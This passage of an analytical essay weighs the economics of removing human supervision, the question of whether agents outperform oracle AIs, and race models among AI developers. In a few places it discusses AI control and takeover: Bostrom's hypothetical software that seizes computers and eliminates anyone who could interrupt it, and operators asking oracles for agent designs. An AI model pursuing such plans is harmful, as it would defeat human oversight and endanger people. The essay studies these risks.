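The company will compare 210 hours with only its own share of the damage from each failure. Suppose each failure does 1,000 hours of damage, of which 150 fall on the company and 850 on hospitals, patients and insurers. The company counts 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 hours per success and chooses the agent. The total for everyone is 257.5 hours per success, more than four times the total under the human arrangement. If the law made the company pay for all of the damage, the agent would be a bad purchase for it.

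So the temptation depends on who bears the losses when the agent fails, as well as on how good the agent is. Liability can shift more of those losses to the operator, but no company can lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster adds nothing to what the company stands to lose. The competitive disadvantage that Grace feared is hardest to accept when supervision mostly guards against unlikely disasters. An operator who drops such supervision will usually save money for years before anything goes wrong, and may conclude that it was never needed.

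### When reviewers fall behind

Software companies offer a way to check some of this, because they use AI heavily and record each step of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

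He et al. had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. However, developers chose when to start using it, and one of the stricter methods showed no statistically significant effect.

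The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. People commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

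At first, human review limited how fast the company could merge changes. Its 90th-percentile time to merge a pull request rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. The time fell because the company had begun to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review, not because reviewers had become faster. For changes that a person commented on, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

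This is good evidence that operators remove people from the loop when people slow the work down. The company's target counted merged changes whether or not anyone had read them, so staff could drop human review without deciding that it was worthless.

The study is weaker evidence about what the company lost. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and they warn that their measures cover only a short period. A bad change to software is often easy to reverse, which puts this company near the end of the invented example where a failure only means trying again. If the code turns out to be hard to maintain, later engineers will have to spend more time on it, and the target did not include their time.

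Factors other than review also limited the gains. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A shortage of reviewers does not obviously explain that difference. The tools presumably had more trouble with old code, or with the older technology in it. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place for them, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound.

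Scientific publishing may go the same way. Kostakos (2026) predicts in an opinion piece, *Ignore the Writing*, that AI will end up both writing and reviewing papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives some reason to regret that outcome. In the study, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms. AI reviewers also repeated each other much more than humans did. Yet replacing just one human reviewer with an AI left the variety of criticism almost unchanged. An editor who is short of reviewers could therefore see little change after replacing one, and discover what the panel had lost only after replacing all three.

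### From code to finished software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and giving people a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The table gives the increase from each kind of tool. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version that the developer publishes.

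| Measure | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

The last cell has no estimate because agents working alone could not publish a release. For all the tools together, Demirer and colleagues put the increase at 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The developers chose their own tools, so some of the gain may reflect a burst of enthusiasm. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of developers an AI autocomplete assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

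Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a formula for how much of an increase at one stage survives to the next:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the factor by which output grew at the earlier stage, and G is the factor by which it grows at the next. The number θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a human share of 1 − θ. Demirer and colleagues fitted a σ of 0.25 and a θ of 0.75, values at which human effort is harder to replace than under Amdahl's law.

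With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. After all five stages between code and releases, the gain would be only about 9%. This assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before, though in practice they could shift time from writing code to other work. The researchers fitted the two values to five results for autocomplete and call the exercise suggestive.

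Demirer and colleagues did not time the people at each stage, so they inferred the human bottleneck from how the gains shrink. The bottleneck could be review, but also testing, design or deciding what to build. Demand for new apps may be another limit. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor or users don't have enough attention for them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. If attention is the limit, an agent that replaced every reviewer would mostly produce more apps that few people use.

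The evidence that handing over more steps leads to more finished software is thin so far, though the tools are changing quickly. The table seems to support Gwern in one respect, since agents that took over more of the work raised releases by 20%, twice as much as autocomplete did. But that figure is an average over several tools, and the increase was 29% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and close to zero for the agents from GitHub and OpenAI. Claude Code's early users may also have been more skilled.

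An operator whose staff are the bottleneck can also add more people. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports Demirer's advice that companies move resources to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Some companies would retrain their developers and others would hire. In the invented example, a drug company that doubled its staff and could split the work evenly would cut their 60 hours to 30. That might be enough to keep people in the loop for a while, but the company would pay more in wages, and a rival's agent would still be five times as fast.

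### Work that nobody can hurry

Some steps are slow however fast people work. Cells take time to grow, and a clinical trial that measures whether patients are still well after two years takes at least two years. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI system cut the time to draft applications for testing new drugs in people by about 97%. If drafting took ten weeks of a hypothetical six-year programme, the company would save a little under ten weeks, or about 3% of the total.

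An agent can even make such work slower. Suppose that 50 of the staff's 60 hours in the earlier example are spent waiting for cells to grow, and that the agent can do the other 10 hours of work in 1. With a perfect oracle, a round takes 51 hours with the agent and 60 with the staff. But if the agent still fails one time in five, and nobody can tell until the cells have grown, each success takes 63.75 hours on average, which is slower than the staff even if a failure only means repeating the round.

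Legal delays have the same effect while they last. A rule that a doctor must approve each patient's treatment requires a person's decision however fast the software becomes. But governments can change such rules, and a company that loses money by waiting has a reason to lobby for a change or run its trials in another country. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

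This is only partly right for biological delays. An agent can't make patients recover sooner, so it can do little to speed up any one trial. But it could save wages and monitor far more experiments at once. If the drug company's staff can manage 20 cell cultures and an agent can manage 500, the company will learn more from each 50-hour wait with the agent. Running more clinical trials at once would be harder, because each additional trial needs its own patients.

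## Whether acting makes an AI better at answering

Some operators may not care much about speed or wages. A research institute, for example, might be willing to wait a year for the best available answer. Such an operator has little reason to want an agent just to avoid the delays that people cause. But Gwern also claims in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be better than tool AIs at inference and learning. If so, even an operator who wants only good answers should prefer an agent.

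### The superset argument

Gwern offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool AI can do, and other things besides. If acting doesn't help with a problem, the agent can do nothing except report its answer, and it will match the tool. If acting does help, the agent can act and beat the tool. Let T be the set of ways a tool AI can handle a problem, A the set of ways an agent can, and V the quality of the resulting answer. T is then a subset of A, so

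max V over A ≥ max V over T

Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help. Where acting is useful, the agent must keep using what it learned for long enough to make up for the effort of learning it. Suppose the drug company's agent spends 100 hours of laboratory time finding out which tests are informative, and this later saves 2 hours on every question. The company saves time overall only if it asks more than 50 questions. Gwern also admits that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools equally intelligent, because the inequality allows them to be equal.

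Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove a stricter version of this claim for language models that can run computer code. Half of their proof is Gwern's point that a model with access to a program can choose not to use it. The other half uses a problem whose answer depends on a function that returns a string of random bits. A model that can't call the function has to guess the string, and with 40 bits its chance of guessing correctly is less than one in a trillion.

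Lin and Xu's practical argument is that code can be much shorter than prose. To check ten million numbers, a model that can run code writes a loop of a few dozen tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). A model limited to prose has to write out every check, and it runs out of room. When Lin and Xu tested this on competition mathematics, the model with a code interpreter clearly did better, including on problems that required insight more than heavy calculation.

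The proof holds for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but an operator gets whatever system the training produces. An agent has more to learn, so on the same budget it may turn out worse. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can take far more computing power to train, and may need either more or less data. He calls reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He expects agents to outperform tools only eventually, as computers and datasets grow.

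V also leaves out harm. Unlike a tool, an agent can run a useful test, but it can also delete the trial records. This makes the first condition harder to meet than it sounds. An agent can learn that a kind of test is useless by running it a few dozen times, but it can't safely learn by trial and error to leave the records alone.

### What there is to choose

The superset argument doesn't show how often acting helps, or by how much. As evidence on both, Gwern lists many machine-learning results, most from the second half of the 2010s, sorted by the level at which the system makes a choice.

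| Level | What the system chooses | What it needs access to |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, and how long to compute | Computing power |
| Training | Which stored examples to study next, and how much to change after each | Its own training program |
| Collecting data | Which new examples to ask for | People or websites that supply them |
| Design | How many layers a network should have, and other settings | Computing power to train and compare many versions |
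| Experiment | What to try next, given what happened last time | A game, a laboratory or a market |

At the first level, a network can spend more steps on a hard question than on an easy one. Its designers have to penalize it for each step, because otherwise it will use as many steps as it can on every question. The third level helps when the data is unbalanced. If a network is trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn to answer "dog" every time, and it would do better if it could select more photographs of cats.

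Gwern's main example for the last level is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it as good as a professional. It then played against itself and became better than any human, partly because it reached positions that nobody had recorded. According to Gwern, programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human would play them.

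AlphaGo is good evidence that acting during training can improve a system's answers. But its games against itself took place inside computers, and its owners could have used the finished program as an oracle that only names the best move. An operator can therefore get this benefit without letting the system act in the world afterwards.

The same is true of most of the table. A network that concentrates on one part of a photograph makes a choice only in a mathematical sense and isn't pursuing a goal in the world. Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that a system can do more when it can model and control more of them. That may be right about the mathematics, since one learning method can handle choices at every level. But the levels need different kinds of access, and an operator can give a system computing power without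 giving it access to a laboratory.

Internal choices can still be dangerous, though. In passages of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom describes software that plans its own search for a solution and might decide to start by getting more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. To cause the catastrophe Bostrom describes, the software must carry out that plan, which requires some way to act outside the machine. If an operator has sealed the oracle off, the plan can do harm only through the answer that people read.

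YouTube's recommendations are a harder case because they are only suggestions. Its engineers replaced a program that predicted the next video with one that learned from the results of its own recommendations. According to Gwern, the work's lead author said in a 2019 talk that this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and that the program could "lead the users toward a different state". Such a program has something like a goal in the world, although it only displays a list. An operator who trained an oracle on whether its users came back for more could produce the same kind of program without giving the oracle access to anything.

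### Choosing the next test

The clearest gain from choosing comes from active learning, in which a system picks the examples it learns from. Suppose the drug company wants to find the highest dose of a compound that cells can survive, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result of each test, or its label, is whether the cells live or die.

If the company picks doses at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests, because 1,000 random doses lie about 0.001 apart on average. It can instead start at 0.5. If the cells live, the threshold is higher, so the company tests 0.75 next. If they die, it tests 0.25. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after 10 tests that range is 1/1,024 wide, slightly less than 0.001.

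*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of at most ε, while active learning needs on the order of log(1/ε). To find the threshold to within a millionth, the company would need about a million random tests but only about 20 chosen ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that, for thresholds like this one, bisection with log₂(m) + 1 labels can match the accuracy that any passive method reaches with m labels.

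Few real problems allow gains this large. *Interactive Machine Learning* warns that they usually appear only when the thing to be learned is simple and errors in the labels are well behaved. If the compound worked only within a window of doses 0.001 wide, a failed test would no longer show whether to raise or lower the dose, so the company might need hundreds of tests just to find the window, however cleverly it chose them. Errors would also require the company to repeat tests. If each test gives the wrong result one time in ten, ten tests in a row have only about a 35% chance of all being correct, and a single mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

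Active learning has often been disappointing in practice. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared ways of coping with a shortage of labelled examples. Active learning improved results by only 1–4% over picking examples at random, and it took a lot of computing. Other methods, such as making altered copies of the labelled examples or learning from unlabelled ones, improved results by up to 60%. Active learning still added something on top of those methods, so Gwern is right that choosing examples helps. But Werner and colleagues recommend it for gaining the last bit of performance, which is a much weaker reason to want an agent than the threshold example suggests.

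Bisection can also be slow, because each test has to wait for the one before. If cells take 50 hours to grow, ten tests in a row take 500 hours, while a company with enough equipment could run all 1,000 tests at once and finish in 50. A compromise is to test 31 evenly spaced doses, find the gap that contains the threshold, and test 31 more doses inside it. This gives the same precision with 62 tests in 100 hours.

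None of this requires an agent. The oracle can name the next dose, and a chemist can run the test and type in the result. The saving comes from using earlier results to choose each test, regardless of who runs it. Good choices also leave the chemist with only 10 tests to run instead of 1,000.

People slow the system down when it has thousands or millions of useful choices to make. Many of those choices are about what to compute or which stored example to study next, so a program can make them without acting on the outside world. The remaining cases are physical experiments that are both numerous and quick. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the system has to learn from its own attempts, and there are far too many for a person to relay each one. This is a strong case for acting,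 but the arm is learning a physical skill, and an operator who wanted only answers might never ask for one.

### One model with and without tools

Developers now sometimes test the same model with and without the ability to search the web and run code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports such a comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists, and on ArxivMath, which uses problems from recent mathematics papers. It also gives two other Anthropic models' results on Humanity's Last Exam.

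| Test and model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| ArxivMath, Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 91.3% |

Tools raised each model's score on the exam by seven or eight points. Opus 4.8 with tools scored slightly higher than its successor, Opus 5, did without them, so adding tools helped about as much as moving to the newer model. A model with web access could look up the answers, so Anthropic blocked sites that it knew discussed the exam, and marked an answer wrong if a review confirmed that the model had found it on such a site.

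On ArxivMath, tools made almost no difference. Opus 5 attempted 49 problems four times each, and the gap between 90.8% and 91.3% is one correct attempt out of 196. A score that high leaves little room to improve, but Opus 5 also scored full marks without tools on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the cutoff for a gold medal was 29 points out of 42. Tools probably help less in mathematics largely because a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, while a question about an obscure fact may not.

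These results support a modest version of Gwern's claim, that a system gives better answers when it can fetch missing information. Searching the web is an action, so a system that does it is no longer a pure oracle, but it is a much more limited action than running a laboratory. Some of the gain might remain if the operator instead gave the model a stored copy of the relevant pages.

The comparison also isn't between a tool AI and an agent in Gwern's sense, because the same trained model took both versions of the test. Lin and Xu describe reinforcement learning as the predominant way to improve reasoning in language models. If Anthropic used it on Opus 5, part of the model's score without tools may come from things it tried during training.

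### One model in two harnesses

A much larger gap appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tests the Astra model on unfamiliar puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by making moves. A harness is a wrapper that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

Astra acted as an agent in both harnesses, choosing a move, seeing the result and choosing again, so this is not a comparison between a tool and an agent. The harnesses differed in what Astra could remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used features designed by OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

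The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a popular comparison that TNW itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from OpenAI's harness and Sol's from the Standard one.

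OpenAI had already found the same effect with Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in using a harness that raises its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

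The gap shows that an operator who has decided to build an agent can gain a lot from a better wrapper, without improving the model. It can't show whether acting makes a model better at answering, because the model acted in both runs. Memory would presumably help an oracle too, since a chemist who asks 50 related questions would get better answers from a system that remembered the earlier questions.

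A fairer test would let one copy of a model play a game and show another copy a recording of someone else playing, then ask both the same questions about the rules. Acting would probably help, since the first copy could choose moves that tested whatever it was unsure about. But it might not need to act much. In OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize credits it with turning unfamiliar games into compact models of their rules. A system gains less from making thousands of extra observations when it is better at working out rules from a few.

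### What prediction alone can teach

Gwern wrote that a tool AI "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". It makes its best guess from a fixed collection of data, and more data of the same kind probably won't help much. Large language models have made the strong form of this claim hard to defend. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, acquired a wide range of knowledge and skills by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, without running experiments or choosing what to read.

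Later reinforcement learning may have added less than one would expect. Lin and Xu describe a theory, from earlier work by Wu and others, that this training mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, and rarely leads it to new ones. If that is right, most of what these models know came from prediction. But the theory covers only models that work purely in text, and Lin and Xu argue that tools let a model escape the limit.

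Prediction worked so well partly because people had already done the acting. The training text records centuries of experiments, mistakes and corrections, and a model can learn from them without repeating them. It can't learn this way about a compound that nobody has made, so somebody has to run a test. A chemist following the oracle's advice can still do that.

Gwern later added to the essay that the idea that a tool AI might develop dangerous plans of its own had seemed "mostly theoretical" until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, proved very good at imitating agents. Gwern's explanation is that imitation is also a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from a stored record of what others did.

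This stretches the term "reinforcement learning" a long way. If predicting a record of other people's actions counts, a system can get the benefits of reinforcement learning without acting, and an operator who wants only good answers has less reason to build an agent. But such a system is also easy to turn into an agent. A model that has learned to predict what people write has also learned to predict what a competent person would do next, and the operator only needs a wrapper to carry out the prediction.

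## How rivalry between operators changes the choice

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, imagined a team that keeps its superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, where only trained security experts can talk to it. He called such a machine "possibly safe but definitely useless", because acting on its advice, for example by mass-producing a cancer drug it describes, already lets it affect the outside world. He also argued that other teams would soon build their own, just as people had chess programs as strong as Deep Blue on their laptops about ten years after it beat Garry Kasparov. Even if the first twenty teams keep their machines in caves, everyone will still have to deal with a rogue superintelligence if the twenty-first is a little less responsible.

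Alexander's twenty-first team lets a dangerous machine out, but in the argument about operators, the team only has to ask a safe oracle for an agent design. Suppose that each of 21 operators has a 5% chance of asking, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. So even though each operator is very likely to refrain, there is about a 66% chance that at least one asks.

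With only three operators, the chance falls to 14%, which is one reason to want few oracles. But if the 5% applies to each year, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the three makes a request within ten years.

The calculation also changes if the operators' decisions are correlated. If all 21 always decide alike, there is only a 5% chance that anybody asks, but if one asks, they all do. If the correlation is partial, the chance of a request can fall in between. Suppose the times are equally likely to be cautious, when each operator has a 1% chance of asking, or reckless, when each has a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one request is about 53%. Operators might decide alike because they follow the same laws, hear about the same accident, or take advice from similar machines. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a game about racing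 to develop AI, and found that the models adopted more extreme policies than people did.

### When an operator would ask

A fixed 5% leaves out the effect of rivalry, which is that an operator may ask because it expects others to. A small invented model shows how this works. Suppose the drug company has one rival with an equally good oracle, and score the outcomes for the drug company as follows:

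- *W* is the value of having its own safe agent.
- *R* is the value to it of a rival's safe agent.
- *O* is the value to it of everyone keeping to oracles.
- A disaster is worth 0.

Let *s* be the chance that an agent turns out safe, and *q* the chance that the rival asks for one if the drug company refrains. The company does better by asking when

sW > (1 − q)O + qsR

The left side is what it can expect from asking. The right side is what it can expect from refraining, when the rival may or may not refrain too. Rearranging gives the level of suspicion at which the company switches:

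q* = (O − sW) / (O − sR)

| Case | W | R | O | s | The company asks once q passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 17% |
| More valuable oracle | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 38% |
| More valuable oracle that also designs safer agents | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14% |
| Friendlier rival | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25% |

In the starting case, the company would refrain if it were sure that its rival would too, since 0.7 is better than 0.6. But it would ask if it thought the chance of its rival asking was a little over one in six. The number of rivals therefore matters even if each is quite trustworthy. If each independently has a 5% chance of asking, the chance that at least one will ask is below the company's threshold with three rivals and above it with four.

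In the second row, a more valuable oracle gives its operator more to lose, which supports Karnofsky's view that an operator with a good enough oracle could do without an agent. With O at 0.9, the company would ask only if it had at least ten such rivals. Alexander's useless machine in the cave is the opposite case, with O at 0. Refraining then protects nothing of value, so the company should ask however much it trusts its rival.

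But an oracle good enough to raise O may also be good enough to design safer agents. If s rises to 0.8, as in the third row, the company is more easily tempted than it was at the start. Which effect is larger depends on whether oracles improve faster at curing diseases or at designing agents, which nobody knows in advance.

O is the value to the company, which may be much less than the value to everyone. If ten drug companies own equally good oracles, they may find the same treatments and compete the price down. Patients would gain a great deal, but the companies might gain little. Similarly, Grace argued in a 2023 article for *Time* that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a lot.

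The model overstates the case for asking in one respect, because it assumes that an operator who asks always gets an agent first. If the rival is equally likely to ask whether or not the operator does, and each side wins half the time when both ask, the threshold in the starting case rises from 17% to about 29%.

### How a race erodes precautions

In that model, the chance *s* that an agent is safe was fixed, but an operator in a hurry can trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose how much safety to give up.

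In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. In the drug company's starting case, R was 0.2, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8.

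Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut just adds risk, at an expected cost of ε/n. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the world faces a 50% chance of disaster although neither team wants one.

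Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
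| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. A higher μ also reduces it, because skill then counts for more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. If the enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front. Teams that don't know the race is close have no reason to accept that much risk. But when both enmity and μ are low, teams that know only their own capability can be more dangerous than teams that know everyone's.

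The model is less informative about whether operators will ask for an agent at all, because every team in it is already building one. No team has a useful oracle to use instead, and none can propose that everyone stop. The model also assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that finishing second hardly matters.

### What a decisive lead is worth

Bostrom called a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. An operator might get one if AI systems began to improve AI quickly, so that a lead of a few months grew too large for anyone to close. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible turning point after which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

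For a state, the test is mostly military. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, but they keep their nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also defeat that deterrent, for instance by tracking every submarine and mobile missile launcher. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a decisive military advantage requires undermining a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. If AI spread gradually, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up.

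There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would go so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. It also cites others who expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. An oracle's answers would be especially easy to steal, since an agent design may be just a file.

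The closest historical case is the short period when only the United States had atomic bombs. Readers argued about it in *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 session of Grace's reading group. One thought the US could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A third suggested that the US would have refused a gamble with even odds of supremacy or destruction. Grace added that even if the US could have won this way, a small group within it would have found it hard to do so.

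Her remark explains much of the difference between a state and a firm, which has a government above it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the same discussion that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources and go unpunished. He added that a firm with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. The prospect of confiscation makes a firm's prize smaller. If the drug company expects the government to take a fifth of what its agent earns, W falls from 1 to 0.8, and the threshold in the starting case rises from 17% to 38%.

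For a firm, losing means bankruptcy at worst, and its owners can still take the medicines that a rival's agent discovers. But since a firm can't lose more than it owns, it may count bankruptcy and a global disaster as equally bad. If it does, R is 0 and the threshold falls to 14%.

A state has no government above it to take its prize away or protect it if it loses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" ψ:

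U = m_own − ψ·m_rival

If ψ is 1, an advance that both states share is worth nothing to either, so a state that thinks this way will put a low value on a world where everyone has equally good oracles. In the drug company's model, an operator whose O is below 0.6 asks for an agent design even when it is certain its rival won't. States may therefore be more tempted than firms, though a state also has a whole population to lose if its agent goes wrong.

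### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. If oracle operators face the same dilemma, trusting each other won't stop them from asking for agent designs, because each gains by asking even when it knows that its rivals will refrain.

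Grace has argued for years that this game is often the wrong model. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) compares three games with simple invented payoffs. In each, a side that builds gives up one unit. In the ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50% chance that the payoffs are those of the arms race and a 50% chance that they are those of the suicide race. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

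| Game | Neither builds | It builds alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, nobody who understands the payoffs would build. In the middle game, each side does best to copy the other, since 0 is better than −1 and −6 is better than −10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. With Grace's numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45%, a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and a suicide race above 90%.

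*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) finds the lower boundary in a more general form. Suppose that the world without advanced AI is worth 0, that winning with a safe AI is worth W, and that disaster is worth −D. Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below

W / (W + D)

The boundary is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who thinks there is no way out of the race. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back could not retaliate after losing, so in his view deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

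The essay is right that this figure is too high for anyone who thinks disaster is much worse than winning is good. The harm from losing doesn't appear in the formula, but Ash's worry still matters because it affects how much the two sides must trust each other. The drug company's starting case is a stag hunt because the company prefers to refrain if its rival does. The value of losing, R, doesn't affect that, but it does change the threshold, which is 14% when R is 0 and 25% when R is 0.5. Operators who dread losing can still race in a stag hunt, because each needs to be almost certain that the other will refrain.

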